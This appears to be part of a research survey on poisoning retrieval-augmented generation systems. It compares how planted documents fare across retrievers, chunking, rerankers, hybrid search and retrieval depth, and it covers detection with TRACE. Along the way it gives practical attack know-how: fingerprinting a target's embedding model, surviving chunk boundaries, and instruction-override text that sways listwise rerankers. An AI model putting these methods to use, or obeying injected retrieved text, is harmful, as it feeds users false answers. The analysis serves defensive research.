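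### Prose checked against the wrong retriever

Li and colleagues ran TabooRAG's rank test with text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI embedding model, while the target used Contriever. With this mismatch, recall was 82.4% on NQ, 70.6% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA.

With Qwen3-32B as the writing model, recall on NQ was 83.3% with BGE-small as the surrogate retriever and 85.2% with the target's own retriever, a difference of two questions out of 108.

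The effect on blocking was no larger. Averaged over the nine target language models, the ASR was 65.7% with the mismatched OpenAI model and 65.8% with Contriever. The ASR rose for some language models and fell for others, by up to 13 points, so the average may hide some real interactions. But it doesn't suggest that knowing the retriever helps in general.

The most likely explanation is that the lenient rank test gives the surrogate retriever little influence on these documents. They rank well mainly because Li and colleagues have the writing model open with a paraphrase of the question and repeat its key terms. The documents therefore overfit little to the surrogate, and the attacker gains little from having the target's retriever. A stricter rank test could make having that retriever more useful, but the attack might then lose more on other retrievers.

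The dataset made a far bigger difference. With the same two retrievers, TabooRAG's recall differed by 29 points between MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. All six attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison showed a similar pattern, with lower recall on MS-MARCO than on NQ and at least 98% on HotpotQA. A planted document can match the whole of a multi-part HotpotQA question, which few genuine passages do. MS-MARCO questions are real web searches against 8.8 million passages, many of which probably match a short search closely. If so, recall on one collection is a poor guide to recall on another, even with the same retrievers.

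### Training against several embedding models at once

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on six retrievers and report near-perfect retrieval on all of them. Confundo was trained with a reward that averages similarity over three embedding models (bge-small-en-v1.5, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Contriever). These three were among the six retrievers tested, so the high rates on them are not evidence of transfer to an unseen retriever.

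The other three were e5-base-v2, BM25 and an open-source hybrid engine. BM25 was only partly new, because Confundo's training reward includes the term-frequency score given above. The hybrid engine presumably combines word matching with embeddings, and Confundo had trained on both. The only clear test on an unseen embedding model is therefore e5-base-v2. The result is encouraging for an attacker, particularly as E5 labels questions and passages differently, but it comes from a single model.

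Two features of the experiment probably made retrieval easier. Confundo's short texts repeat much of the question and contain little else. The default dataset also consists of questions about Harry Potter, where a planted text probably faces less competition than it would among millions of passages on every subject. But the target retrieved only three chunks, which makes the test stricter than retrieving the usual five.

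The ablation with single embedding models gives better evidence that averaging helps, because it keeps the dataset and the length limit the same. The gain on unseen retrievers is expected, but it is more surprising that training on three models also beat training on the target retriever alone, because overfitting to the wrong retriever cannot explain that result.

At least two explanations are possible. Averaging over three models may give a steadier training signal, or text free of one model's quirks may be clearer to the language model that writes the answer. Hu and colleagues report the ablation as ASR, which combines retrieval and generation, so retrieval rates for the single-model versions would help separate these explanations.

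Access to several models does not seem to be enough. According to Hu and colleagues, Joint-GCG and another attack, PR-Attack, also used the three embedding models to produce their documents, yet Confundo still had a clear advantage in retrieval. Part of that advantage may come from training for documents being split into chunks, so we cannot credit all of it to averaging.

### Identifying the target's embedding model

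An attacker may be able to reduce the mismatch by identifying the target's embedding model. Wang and colleagues point out that RAG systems often cite their sources, which in effect reveals the top retrieved documents. Embedding models rank the same documents differently, so this list is evidence of which model the target uses. If part of the collection is public, as with Wikipedia, an attacker can compare the list with candidate models' rankings.

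An attacker could learn a lot about which retriever the target uses from a few questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong candidate picks the same top passage as the target's retriever for 70% of questions. If the questions are independent, the two would agree on ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Ten questions is far fewer than the thousands of queries that Jamming needs, and they can be ordinary questions.

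In practice the evidence is often less clear. The system may cite only the passages used in the answer, or show them in a different order from the retriever's ranking. A reranker or a word-matching component would alter the ranking, and splitting the documents into different chunks would change the scores. The method also fails if the system's actual model is not among the candidates, for example if a company has fine-tuned its own.

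An attacker who knows the model's name may still not have full access to it. Anyone can pay to compute embeddings with a commercial model, which is enough for TabooRAG's rank test or the similarity term in Confundo's reward, but Joint-GCG needs the model's parameters.

The value of knowing the target's retriever depends on the attack. For TabooRAG, using that retriever instead of BGE-small gained about two questions in 108. For Joint-GCG against BGE, tuning on the right retriever raised the share of documents retrieved by 12 to 19 points, but this assumes the attacker can also see the real competing documents. Tuning on BGE with invented competing documents was only two to four points better than tuning on Contriever with real ones, so most of the benefit also requires some knowledge of the collection.

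## What do chunking, hybrid search and reranking change?

In most of the experiments so far, a planted document enters the index whole and a single retriever selects the text given to the language model. Operators often add chunking, hybrid search and reranking. These steps can greatly weaken an attack tuned without them, as in one set of tests where PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 88% to 13%. They can also help an attack, as in another test where a reranker raised TabooRAG's ASR from 76% to 90%.

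### How chunking splits a poisoned passage

A poisoned passage often sits inside a longer document, such as a web page, and the attacker does not know where the operator's software will split it into chunks. Hu and colleagues describe how a boundary can fall in the middle of the passage, either by chance or because the operator uses smaller chunks than the attacker expected. One chunk can then contain the words that match the question while the next contains the false claim, so the retriever returns the harmless chunk and misses the harmful one.

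The risk depends on the length of the passage. If the software cuts every C tokens and a passage of L tokens starts at a random point, the chance of a cut inside the passage is

P(cut) = min(1, (L − 1) / C)

Confundo's texts have at most 40 tokens, and Hu and colleagues set the target's chunk size to 128 tokens, so a cut falls inside a text about 30% of the time. AuthChain's documents average 115 words, or roughly 143 tokens, so an average one is too long to fit in a chunk. The formula assumes that neighbouring chunks do not overlap. In many systems they do, and if the overlap is at least as long as the passage, some chunk always contains all of it.

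Hu and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations missed this problem because they used documents too short to need chunking. They report that the earlier attacks work well on such documents but much less well once documents are chunked. With 128-token chunks and Llama3-8B as the generator, AuthChain, the best of the four earlier attacks they tested, had an ASR of 54%, compared with 88% for Confundo.

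Most of that 34-point lead may come from training for the pipeline. In the ablation without that training, Confundo's ASR was only five points above AuthChain's.

Confundo had the highest ASR at every target chunk size Hu and colleagues tested. Some of the earlier attacks improved with larger chunks, which is consistent with smaller chunks having split their poisoned texts. Confundo's ASR fell slightly, because a 40-token text makes up less of a larger chunk and so influences its embedding less. Larger chunks therefore help long poisoned documents and can slightly weaken short ones.

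The same researchers also tried Confundo on a long document, the web page of a fictitious academic. The system answered 40 questions about the person correctly from the original page, but only two after they added the poisoned text, so chunking a page of realistic length did not protect it. But the attacker owned the whole page, which is easier to exploit than a collection full of other people's accurate pages to which the attacker can add only one passage.

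### What a reranker scores

An embedding retriever encodes the question and the passage separately. The most common kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes both as a single input and outputs a relevance score. A cross-encoder is slower, so operators apply it only to a shortlist from the retriever. A general language model can also rerank. In listwise reranking, it reads the question and all the candidates in one prompt and writes out a new order.

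Reranking affects an attacker in three ways. A string that exploits a quirk of one embedding model won't necessarily score well on a cross-encoder. A listwise reranker takes every candidate as part of its prompt, so a candidate can contain instructions aimed at the reranker. And to choose the best five passages, a reranker needs more than five candidates, so the operator has to retrieve a longer shortlist. A poisoned document that the retriever ranks eighth may then reach the generator, whereas a system that simply used the retriever's top five would have ignored it.

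### Earlier attacks under chunking and reranking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three earlier misleading attacks on six language models and three datasets. They first used a retriever alone, then added chunking and a cross-encoder. They also tested their own attack, Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP), which they tuned for chunking and reranking. The table gives the results on NQ with GPT-4o.

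| Attack | ASR, retriever only | ASR, with chunking and reranking | Signal retained in 128-character chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88% | 13% | 0.32 |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% | 0.34 |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% | 0.30 |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% | 0.81 |

The pattern was the same for the other models and datasets. The three earlier attacks scored between 84% and 96% with a retriever alone and between 12% and 37% with the longer pipeline.

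The last column is the median over 100 documents of a ratio that Nie and colleagues call the signal retention rate. For a document d, a question Q and the retriever's similarity score S, it is

SRR = max S(Q, c) / S(Q, d)

where the maximum is over the chunks c of the document. A value of 1 means that the best chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did. For the earlier attacks, the median was about 0.7 with 512-character chunks and 0.3 with 128-character chunks. According to Nie and colleagues, a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.7 for a reranker to promote it reliably.

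These chunks are measured in characters and are very small. A 128-character chunk holds about 20 words, while the 128-token chunks in the Confundo tests hold about 100 words. Even the largest chunks that Nie and colleagues tried are shorter than that, so the retention figures apply to much harsher chunking than Hu and colleagues found to work best.

The figure for PoisonedRAG is also hard to explain. Its black-box documents contain a copy of the question, and a typical NQ question fits easily within 128 characters. A chunk containing little besides the question should match it better than the whole document does, giving a ratio above 1. Retention also doesn't predict which attacks lose most, since Joint-GCG retained the least signal of the three earlier attacks but kept the highest ASR.

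Chunking and reranking enter the main comparison together, so it cannot tell us how much of PoisonedRAG's 75-point loss each of them caused. The best evidence on this comes from removing parts of CRCP, which searches for a document that maximises

λ₁·L_ret + λ₂·L_rr + λ₃·L_coh − λ₄·L_bound

L_ret is the retriever's score, averaged over several ways of chunking the document. L_rr is the reranker's score. L_coh measures how closely the words of a chunk, read in context, match the question. L_bound measures how much a chunk's retrieval score changes when the chunk's boundaries move.

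| Version of CRCP (NQ, GPT-4o) | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92% |
| Without the boundary term | 61% |
| Without the reranker term | 56% |
| Without the coherence term | 43% |
| Retrieval term only | 14% |

In this test, removing the term that prepares for moved chunk boundaries lowered the attack's score by 31 points, and removing the one for the reranker lowered it by 36, so both steps seem to matter. But the losses from removing each of the three terms separately add up to 116 points, while removing all three together lowered the score by only 78. Their effects overlap, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of chunking from that of reranking.

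I would rely on the direction of these results more than on their size. In their text, Nie and colleagues report losses of 19 points from removing the coherence term and 11 from removing the boundary term, but the figures in their table give losses of 49 and 31. They also report an ASR of 45% with the reranker term at a quarter of its default weight, which is lower than the 56% they report with no reranker term at all.

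CRCP's own 92% result is weak evidence about an unfamiliar target, because in the main setting the attacker tunes on open models from the same architecture family as the target's. Across three retrievers and two rerankers, the ASR was roughly 88–94% with 512-character chunks and 80–86% with 128-character chunks, so very small chunks still lower the ASR of an attack designed for them by up to about ten points.

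Late chunking lowered CRCP's ASR with 128-character chunks by about ten more percentage points, to 70–77%. In late chunking, the embedding model reads the whole document before the software divides it, so each chunk's embedding reflects some of the surrounding text. With 512-character chunks, late chunking made almost no difference.

### A frozen context compared with the whole pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows poisoned documents through each stage separately. It studies attacks that edit a product listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. Earlier work on such attacks reported success rates of up to about 80%, but placed the edited listing directly in the language model's context. This setup, which Yin and colleagues call a frozen context, does not test whether the edit makes the listing harder to retrieve.

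Their system searches a public collection of Amazon products. A retriever, either BM25 or the embedding model BGE-large, returns ten listings for a query. A listwise reranker orders them, and the generator reads the top five and recommends three. Qwen3-8B is both reranker and generator. They used 200 queries for each retriever. In the main experiment they attacked the listing the reranker had ranked last of the ten, so without an attack the retriever returns every target but none reaches the generator.

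They tested seven attacks of three kinds:

- The instruction override attack adds a fixed passage telling the model to ignore its task and follow the attacker.
- STS, SRP and RAF use gradients to tune a short string of about 30 tokens.
- TAP, CORE-review and CORE-reason use a language model to write and repeatedly improve the added text.

The frozen-context test kept the original ten candidate listings but replaced the last one with its edited version. The end-to-end test put the edited listing back in the collection, rebuilt the index and ran the whole system. The gradient-based and CORE attacks were tuned on Qwen3-8B, the same language model they were tested against, so any loss in their effectiveness in the end-to-end test came from the pipeline.

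With a reranker in the system, the product of attack recall and success given retrieval gains a middle factor:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(in top five | retrieved) × P(recommended | in top five)

The table shows this calculation for CORE-reason with the embedding retriever, which is the strongest case, and for instruction override with BM25, which is one of the weakest cases outside the gradient-based group.

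| Stage | CORE-reason, embedding retriever | Instruction override, BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| In the retriever's top ten | 98.5% of all listings | 50.5% of all listings |
| In the reranker's top five | 72.5% of all, 74% of those retrieved | 15.5% of all, 31% of those retrieved |
| Recommended by the generator | 59.0% of all, 81% of those in the top five | 12.0% of all, 77% of those in the top five |

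Once the generator had read the listing, instruction override and CORE-reason did about equally well, so nearly all of the 47-point difference in ASR arose earlier, in retrieval and reranking. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure of instruction override mainly to retrieval, but with BM25 the reranker lowered its ASR slightly more. With everything else unchanged, override's ASR would have been 23% if the retriever had returned its listings as often as CORE-reason's, and 29% if the reranker had instead passed them on as often as CORE-reason's.

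With BM25, the reranker put 65% of the override listings in its top five when the context was frozen, compared with 31% of those retrieved in the end-to-end test. Position in the list is a likely reason, because the frozen-context test skips retrieval and always places the edited listing tenth, and this reranker was more likely to promote an attack near the end of its input. When Yin and colleagues moved the same listings from tenth place to sixth, the share of override listings in the reranker's top three fell from 66% to 31%. In the end-to-end test, the retriever determines the position and the attacker has little control over it.

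The next table shows results for the same products in three versions of the system, averaged over the two retrievers. In the version without a reranker, the generator reads all ten listings, with the edited one last.

| Attack | Frozen context, no reranker | Frozen context, reranker | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
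| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The gradient-based attacks averaged 2% or less in the whole pipeline, and the highest figure for any one retriever was 2.5%. The first column shows that they were already failing when the generator read them directly, so the pipeline had almost no success rate left to reduce. Yin and colleagues conclude that these attacks collapse before they reach the generator, and the retriever did lose about a quarter of the listings, but the results are poor evidence that retrieval and reranking stop gradient-based attacks in general. Joint-GCG is a fairer test because it also tunes for retrieval.

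The size of the overstatement also depends on the listing's original rank. For listings that began in tenth place, the average ASR over all seven attacks was 30% with a frozen context and 23% end to end. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with listings that the reranker had put sixth, just outside the generator's context, and the average was 33% under both protocols. For these listings, TAP did about as well end to end as with a frozen context, the override attack lost about a third of its successes, and both CORE attacks did better. CORE-reason with the embedding retriever rose from 55.0% to 75.5%. An evaluation with a frozen context can therefore understate an attack's success as well as overstate it.

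The design has some limits. Every target was already in the retriever's top ten, so an edit could make a target drop out but could not bring one in from outside. The attacker also edits a real product listing that already matches the query, whereas most attacks in this field require writing a new document. A system that used a different reranking model, or that also considered sales figures and customer ratings, might give quite different results.

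### When extra stages help the attacker

Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG against six versions of the target, using NQ questions and GPT-5.2 as the generator. Each version used either embedding search alone or hybrid search, followed by no reranker, BGE-Reranker-V2-M3 or Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B.

| Target's retrieval | Recall | ASR | Success given retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
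| Embedding search, BGE reranker | 85.2% | 77.8% | 91% |
| Embedding search, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 89.8% | 92% |
| Hybrid search | 95.4% | 84.3% | 88% |
| Hybrid search, BGE reranker | 80.6% | 75.9% | 94% |
| Hybrid search, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 88.9% | 91% |

Chunking, hybrid search and reranking changed the ASR almost entirely by changing how often the attacker's document was retrieved. Once GPT-5.2 had read the document, the attack's success rate stayed between 88% and 94%.

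Hybrid search may have raised recall because of how the two rankings are merged. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common method, scores each document by summing 1 / (60 + rank) over the two lists. Suppose a poisoned document ranks sixth by embedding similarity and, because it repeats the question's words, first by BM25. It scores 1/66 + 1/61, or 0.032. A genuine passage that ranks fifth by embedding similarity and thirtieth by BM25 scores 1/65 + 1/90, or 0.026. The poisoned document now ranks above the genuine passage, whereas it would have just missed the top five on embeddings alone.

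The same arithmetic lowers the rank of a document tuned to one embedding model with tokens unrelated to the question. Such a document might rank first on that model and two-hundredth by BM25, which would give it a score of 0.020, below that of the same genuine passage. Hybrid search should therefore defend better against optimised strings than against prose that restates the question, though Li and colleagues did not test the other attacks on these pipelines.

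The two rerankers had very different effects. After embedding search, the Qwen3 reranker raised recall from about 89 questions out of 108 to 106. It must have been choosing from more than five candidates, because it recovered documents that the retriever alone had not ranked in the top five. The BGE reranker recovered about three documents after embedding search, but after hybrid search it removed about 16 that would otherwise have reached the generator, and the ASR fell slightly below that of plain embedding search. For this attack, the choice of reranker changes recall by 13 to 17 points, so an attacker learns very little from knowing only that the target has one.

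Hu and colleagues also tested Confundo with a reranker, bge-reranker-large. Confundo's ASR was 78%, down from 88% in the default system, while AuthChain's was 55%, practically unchanged from 54%. They attribute the limited effect to the order of the entries making little difference to the answer. That explanation fits a reranker that only reorders the three chunks the generator would have read anyway. If the test worked that way, the reranker could not have removed any poisoned text, and the result is weak evidence about a reranker that selects from a longer list.

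### Why the same reranker removes one attack and promotes another

A reranker orders passages by its own measure of relevance and has no information about who wrote them, so an attack gains if the attacker's document scores well on that measure. TabooRAG's documents restate the question and, as Li and colleagues require, keep to an encyclopedic or legal style. A model trained to find passages about the question can score such a document above many genuine ones. CORE-reason gains in a similar way at retrieval. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which explains why its ASR rose when Yin and colleagues replaced the frozen candidates with a real search.

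TAP, by contrast, got the generator to recommend 77.5% of the products when there was no reranker, far more than any other attack. But TAP tuned its text using feedback from the generator's recommendations, not from the reranker's ranking. When a reranker was added, many of the listings ranked between sixth and tenth and never reached the generator. An attacker who tested only the generator would therefore have chosen TAP over CORE-reason, even though CORE-reason worked better against the whole system.

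The instruction override attack depends on the kind of reranker. Its fixed passage is unrelated to the product, so it dilutes the listing and lowers its search rank. But a listwise reranker is a language model that generates the ranking, and the passage gives it an instruction. With this kind of reranker, the ASR in the frozen context rose from 11% to 43.5%. A cross-encoder only scores each pair and generates no text, so it would probably help the attack much less. Yin and colleagues used only a listwise reranker.

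The studies still conflict. PoisonedRAG's documents restate the question as plainly as TabooRAG's do, yet nearly all of them failed in the tests by Nie and colleagues. The most plausible explanation is that chunking split the documents and reranking then placed the pieces below genuine passages. If one small chunk holds the copied question and another holds the false claim, the first answers nothing and the second barely mentions the subject, so a cross-encoder would probably rank a genuine passage above both. As far as the reported set-up shows, TabooRAG's documents were reranked whole. Running PoisonedRAG through the same cross-encoders without splitting its documents would test this explanation. If its ASR stayed near 88%, an operator who uses large chunks should expect little protection from the reranker.

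## What happens when the target retrieves more or fewer documents?

A target that retrieves more documents than the attacker expected can be easier or harder to attack. A poisoned document that would have just missed the context may now reach it, but it then competes with more clean documents. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well the poisoned document ranks and how its text addresses the competing evidence. PoisonedRAG's success rate falls once the system retrieves more texts than the attacker planted, whereas an attack called CorruptRAG works about as well when the system retrieves 30 documents as when it retrieves five.

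### How k changes recall and success

Suppose the operator changes k and the retriever's ranking stays the same. The ten best documents always include the five best, so a poisoned document that reaches the context at k = 5 is still there at k = 10. Writing R(k) for attack recall and S(k) for success given retrieval,

R(k + 1) ≥ R(k)

ASR(k) = R(k) × S(k)

The ranking may change if the system has a reranker and the operator lengthens its shortlist along with k.

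S(k), however, can fall as k grows, because an added document may contain the right answer. It can also fall when no answer changes, because S(k) is an average over the questions for which the retriever found the poisoned document, and that set grows with k. Raising k from 5 to 10 adds the questions for which the poisoned document ranked sixth to tenth, and the document may be less persuasive on those questions.

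When the operator raises k to k′, the ASR rises if

R(k′) / R(k) > S(k) / S(k′)

Recall cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much the attacker can gain from a larger k. At best, every poisoned document enters the context and the ASR equals S(k′), so the ASR rises only if S(k′) is higher than its previous value.

This limit varies widely between attacks in Li and colleagues' NQ results at k = 5. With full recall, TabooRAG's success given retrieval could fall from 93% to about 76%, its ASR at k = 5, before the larger k reduced its ASR. For WDoS, whose document the retriever usually missed, success given retrieval could fall from 69% to 25%. Jamming's recall was already 96.3%, so a fall from 22.3% to 21.5% would cancel the gain. A larger k should therefore help TabooRAG and WDoS more than Jamming. Full recall is optimistic, though, and if TabooRAG's recall rose only to 90%, its success given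 retrieval would have to stay above 85%.

A smaller k reverses both effects. At k = 1, the poisoned document is either the whole context or absent, so the ASR is the share of questions on which it ranks first, multiplied by its success rate as the only document in the context. PoisonedRAG's generation condition already requires each poisoned text to work alone, so cutting k to one protects the target from this attack only on questions where a genuine passage outranks the poisoned ones.

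### The attacker's share of the context

If the attacker plants n documents for a question, their largest possible share of the retrieved documents is

min(n, k) / k

| Documents retrieved (k) | One planted (n = 1) | Five planted (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |

Zou and colleagues varied both numbers in the formula, k and the number of planted texts per question. With five planted texts, PoisonedRAG's ASR was high up to k = 5 and fell as k increased further. Beyond k = 5 the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts, so the whole decline came from lower success given retrieval. With k fixed at 5, the ASR rose until the attacker had planted five texts and then levelled off, because the context held only five texts.

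In a third test, they varied how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned and picked the poisoned texts at random. The ASR rose as more texts were poisoned and was very high when more than three were. Because this test leaves the retriever out, it shows that the share of poisoned texts itself affects PoisonedRAG's success.

The poisoned share of the context is still a poor predictor of success across attacks. Confundo plants one text of at most 40 tokens, and the default target of Hu and colleagues gives the generator three chunks of 128 tokens. The poisoned chunk is a third of the context and the planted text only about a tenth, yet the ASR with Llama3-8B was 88%.

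### One document among five, and among thirty

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind HijackRAG, tested PoisonedRAG with a single planted document. They used the same default retriever and k = 5 as Zou and colleagues, and both groups included GPT-3.5-Turbo among their generators. The table compares their results for the black-box form of the attack.

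| Dataset | ASR, five planted | ASR, one planted |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 92% | 54% |
| HotpotQA | 98% | 60% |
| MS-MARCO | 89% | 55% |

The retriever returned the single document for at least 97% of questions on every dataset, so nearly all of the loss occurred during generation. Each study drew its own questions, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge replies instead of matching strings. The judge does not seem to explain the drop, because in a check on MS-MARCO with another generator, the single-document attack's ASR was 69% with the judge and 58% with string matching.

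Cutting the attacker's share of the retrieved documents from nearly 100% to 20% therefore prevented less than half of the successful attacks. One reason is that many of the other four documents do not answer the question. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five texts retrieved without an attack for each of 50 NQ questions, and most questions had fewer than three relevant texts. If a model picked at random among the documents that offer an answer, it would pick a single poisoned document half the time when there was one gold document, and a third of the time when there were two.

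This also suggests that the extra documents retrieved with a larger k often compete only weakly with the attacker's. They matter most when they contain the right answer, which is less likely further down the ranking. Raising k is therefore a milder test of an attack than deliberately adding gold documents.

The number of poisoned and gold documents does not fully explain the drop in ASR, though. At k = 10, PoisonedRAG's five texts should still outnumber the gold documents on most NQ questions, but its ASR had already begun to fall. A clear genuine passage may influence the answer more than several poisoned ones, particularly if it agrees with what the model learned in training.

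Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to work with one poisoned document per question. The document presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current, which gives the model a reason to disregard the other documents. The attacker has to know the correct answer to write it. One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the text into smoother prose. Across three datasets and four GPT models at k = 5, the two versions had ASRs between 84% and 98%, compared with 52–83% for single-document PoisonedRAG.

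They then raised the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 30. (They call this number N, which Zou and colleagues use for the number of planted texts.) The largest share of the retrieved documents that the attack could supply fell from 20% to about 3%, but they report similar ASRs throughout on NQ and MS-MARCO. Recall at k = 5 was already 95–99%, so a rise in recall could have offset only a small fall in the success rate when the attack's text was retrieved.

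Poisoned documents make up a far smaller share of the retrieved set for CorruptRAG at k = 30 than for PoisonedRAG at k = 10, yet only PoisonedRAG's success rate had clearly fallen. The content of the documents is a likely explanation. A PoisonedRAG text states a false fact, and each unpoisoned document that contradicts it is evidence against it. A CorruptRAG text claims that older sources are wrong, which applies to any number of those documents. The two sweeps also used different generators, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, so the model may explain part of the difference. Running single-document PoisonedRAG from k = 5 to k = 30 on GPT-4o-mini would separate the two explanations.

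### A study of 432 configurations

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied k together with six other features of the target and tested every combination:

- two datasets, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with 100 pairs of similar questions;
- three retrievers: BM25, the embedding model BGE, and a graph retriever that follows links between related documents;
- k = 2, 3 or 5;
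- three arrangements of the collection: one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean, or two poisoned;
- chunks of 512 or 768 tokens;
- overlaps of 64 or 100 tokens between chunks;
- two generators, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b.

For the attack, a language model wrote a misleading encyclopedic passage for each question. The passage opened with the question and the false claim, then repeated the question's key terms. Pereira and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each outcome, so each coefficient estimates the average effect of one change with the other features held constant. The table gives these effects in percentage points, and the text below it explains how the ranges were derived from the published coefficients.

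| Change to the target | Attack recall | No answer | Correct answer | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k from 2 to 3 | +4.2 | −3.9 | −0.5 to +6.0 | −2.1 to +4.4 |
| k from 2 to 5 | +9.2 | −5.4 | +1.0 to +6.0 | −0.6 to +4.4 |
| BM25 to BGE | −4.0 | −2.5 | +9.8 | −7.3 |
| BM25 to graph retriever | −17.0 | +7.8 | +6.5 | −14.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | none | −8.0 | −8.8 | +16.9 |

Pereira and colleagues list only the five largest effects on each outcome. The effect of k is not listed for correct answers or ASR, so it can be no larger than the smallest effects listed, which are 6.0 points for correct answers and 4.4 for ASR, in either direction. Each reply is a refusal, a correct answer or a success for the attack, so the last three columns of a row must sum to zero. They do, to within rounding, in the rows with complete figures. Raising k from 2 to 5 lowered the share of refusals by 5.4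 points, so the other two outcomes must have risen by a combined 5.4 points. Together with the limits on each effect, this gives the ranges above.

For every hundred questions, raising k from 2 to 5 put the poisoned passage into the context on about nine more, but at most about four more attacks succeeded. Either the passage often failed on the questions where it was newly retrieved, or the extra documents corrected some answers on other questions. Both explanations are consistent with S(k) falling as k grows, and the averages don't show which is right. The choice of generator and the choice of retriever each affected the ASR more than k did.

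Blocking attacks may be harder at a larger k, since the drop in refusals suggests that a model with more documents is more willing to answer. This remains a guess because Pereira and colleagues tested only a misleading attack.

Adding or poisoning a second database changed the attacker's share without changing k. Adding a clean second database lowered the ASR by 4.4 points, and then poisoning it raised the ASR by 6.2 points. The ASR with two poisoned databases was therefore only about two points higher than with one poisoned database alone. We would expect little difference, because copying the whole poisoned collection doubles both the honest and the poisoned documents and so leaves the attacker's share unchanged.

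#### Interactions with the retriever and the generator

The effect of k also depended on the rest of the system. Pereira and colleagues fitted a second regression to the ASR, with terms for combinations of two or three features, and scored each combination by the average absolute value of its coefficients.

| Combination | Average size (points of ASR) |
|---|---|
| Dataset and retriever | 15.5 |
| Dataset, retriever and k | 13.4 |
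| Dataset, generator and retriever | 7.7 |
| Dataset and generator | 7.0 |
| Retriever and k | 5.6 |

Recall of poisoned passages explains much of why the effect of k depends on the dataset and retriever. On HotpotQA, nearly every poisoned passage reached the context at the larger values of k with every retriever, so raising k further could add few more. BM25 generally retrieved more poisoned passages than the other retrievers. When retrieval was weak, raising k often raised the ASR. With a better retriever, the extra documents seem to have included more useful evidence for the correct answer.

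None of these five combines k with the generator. Across the database arrangements and values of k, gpt-oss-120b answered more often than Llama 4 Scout and followed the poisoned passage more often. On this evidence, an attacker who misjudges k makes a similar error with either model, though two models are a small sample.

The interaction sizes are averages of absolute values, so they don't indicate direction, and noise would put them above zero even if every true effect were zero. Noise inflates the three-way terms most because each is estimated from fewer configurations, and the study reports no standard errors. Its results also don't cover contexts of 10 or 20 passages, since it stops at k = 5, where one poisoned passage is still a fifth of the context.

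### Dilution and detection

Planting fewer documents can also make an attack harder to detect. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for influential words shared by several retrieved documents. It uses gradients to find the words in each document that most affect the model's readiness to answer. A word or phrase that recurs in enough documents becomes a candidate, and a second gradient test must then confirm its influence in enough of them.

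Chen and colleagues kept the number of retrieved documents at five and reduced the number of poisoned ones. They used PoisonedRAG's documents and averaged the results over three models and three datasets. The second column shows how many documents are needed at each of the two steps.

| Poisoned documents among the five | Documents needed | Attacks flagged | Attacker's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
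| 5 | 4, then 3 | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 4, then 3 | 23% | 9% |
| 3 | 3, then 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 | 4, then 3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2, then 2 | 68% | 8% |

Much of the drop in detections with three poisoned documents comes from the threshold, which requires an answer to appear in four documents. The attacker's answer can meet it only if an honest document also contains that answer. Lowering the threshold to three restored most of the detections. Attacks with a single poisoned document are harder to detect. The loosest setting flagged 68% of them but identified the attacker's answer in only 8%, so words shared by the honest documents probably triggered most of the alerts.

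These figures are detection rates, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the diluted attacks still changed the answer. They argue that planting fewer documents helps an attacker avoid detection but weakens the attack. The drop in PoisonedRAG's ASR with one document supports this argument. CorruptRAG is a counterexample, since its single document succeeded on at least 84% of questions and contains no repetition across documents for this kind of detector to find.

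A larger k makes TRACE raise more false alarms. With five poisoned documents and the stricter thresholds, it flagged 99% of attacks at k = 20, up from 88% at k = 5. But it also flagged 85% of questions with no attack, up from 13%, because words have more chances to recur when more clean documents are retrieved. An operator who raises k would have to recalibrate the detector.

### Which results test an unexpected k?

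A different k than the attacker expected should matter more if the attacker tuned the document for a particular k. Most of the experiments above use documents that weren't tuned for any k, so they show how well a fixed attack works on different targets but give less evidence of how much a wrong guess about k weakens it.

Confundo comes closest to testing transfer. During training, the surrogate model read each poisoned text as its only document, and Hu and colleagues then planted the finished texts in targets with several values of k. Confundo kept a large lead over the earlier attacks even when k was large. Its own ASR could still have fallen as k grew, because this result only compares it with other attacks.

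PoisonedRAG's test of k is partly a transfer test. Zou and colleagues check each text alone, whatever the target's k, but the attacker also has to choose how many texts to plant. Five texts can fill the context at k = 5 but not at k = 10, so the drop in attack success at larger k measures the effect of planting too few. Their test of the number of planted texts keeps the target's k fixed, so it does not measure transfer.

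CorruptRAG's fixed pattern and the passages in the 432-configuration study use no surrogate context, so they were not tuned for a particular k. Their results across different values of k are useful evidence about robustness, but they don't show whether an attack tuned for one k would fail at another.

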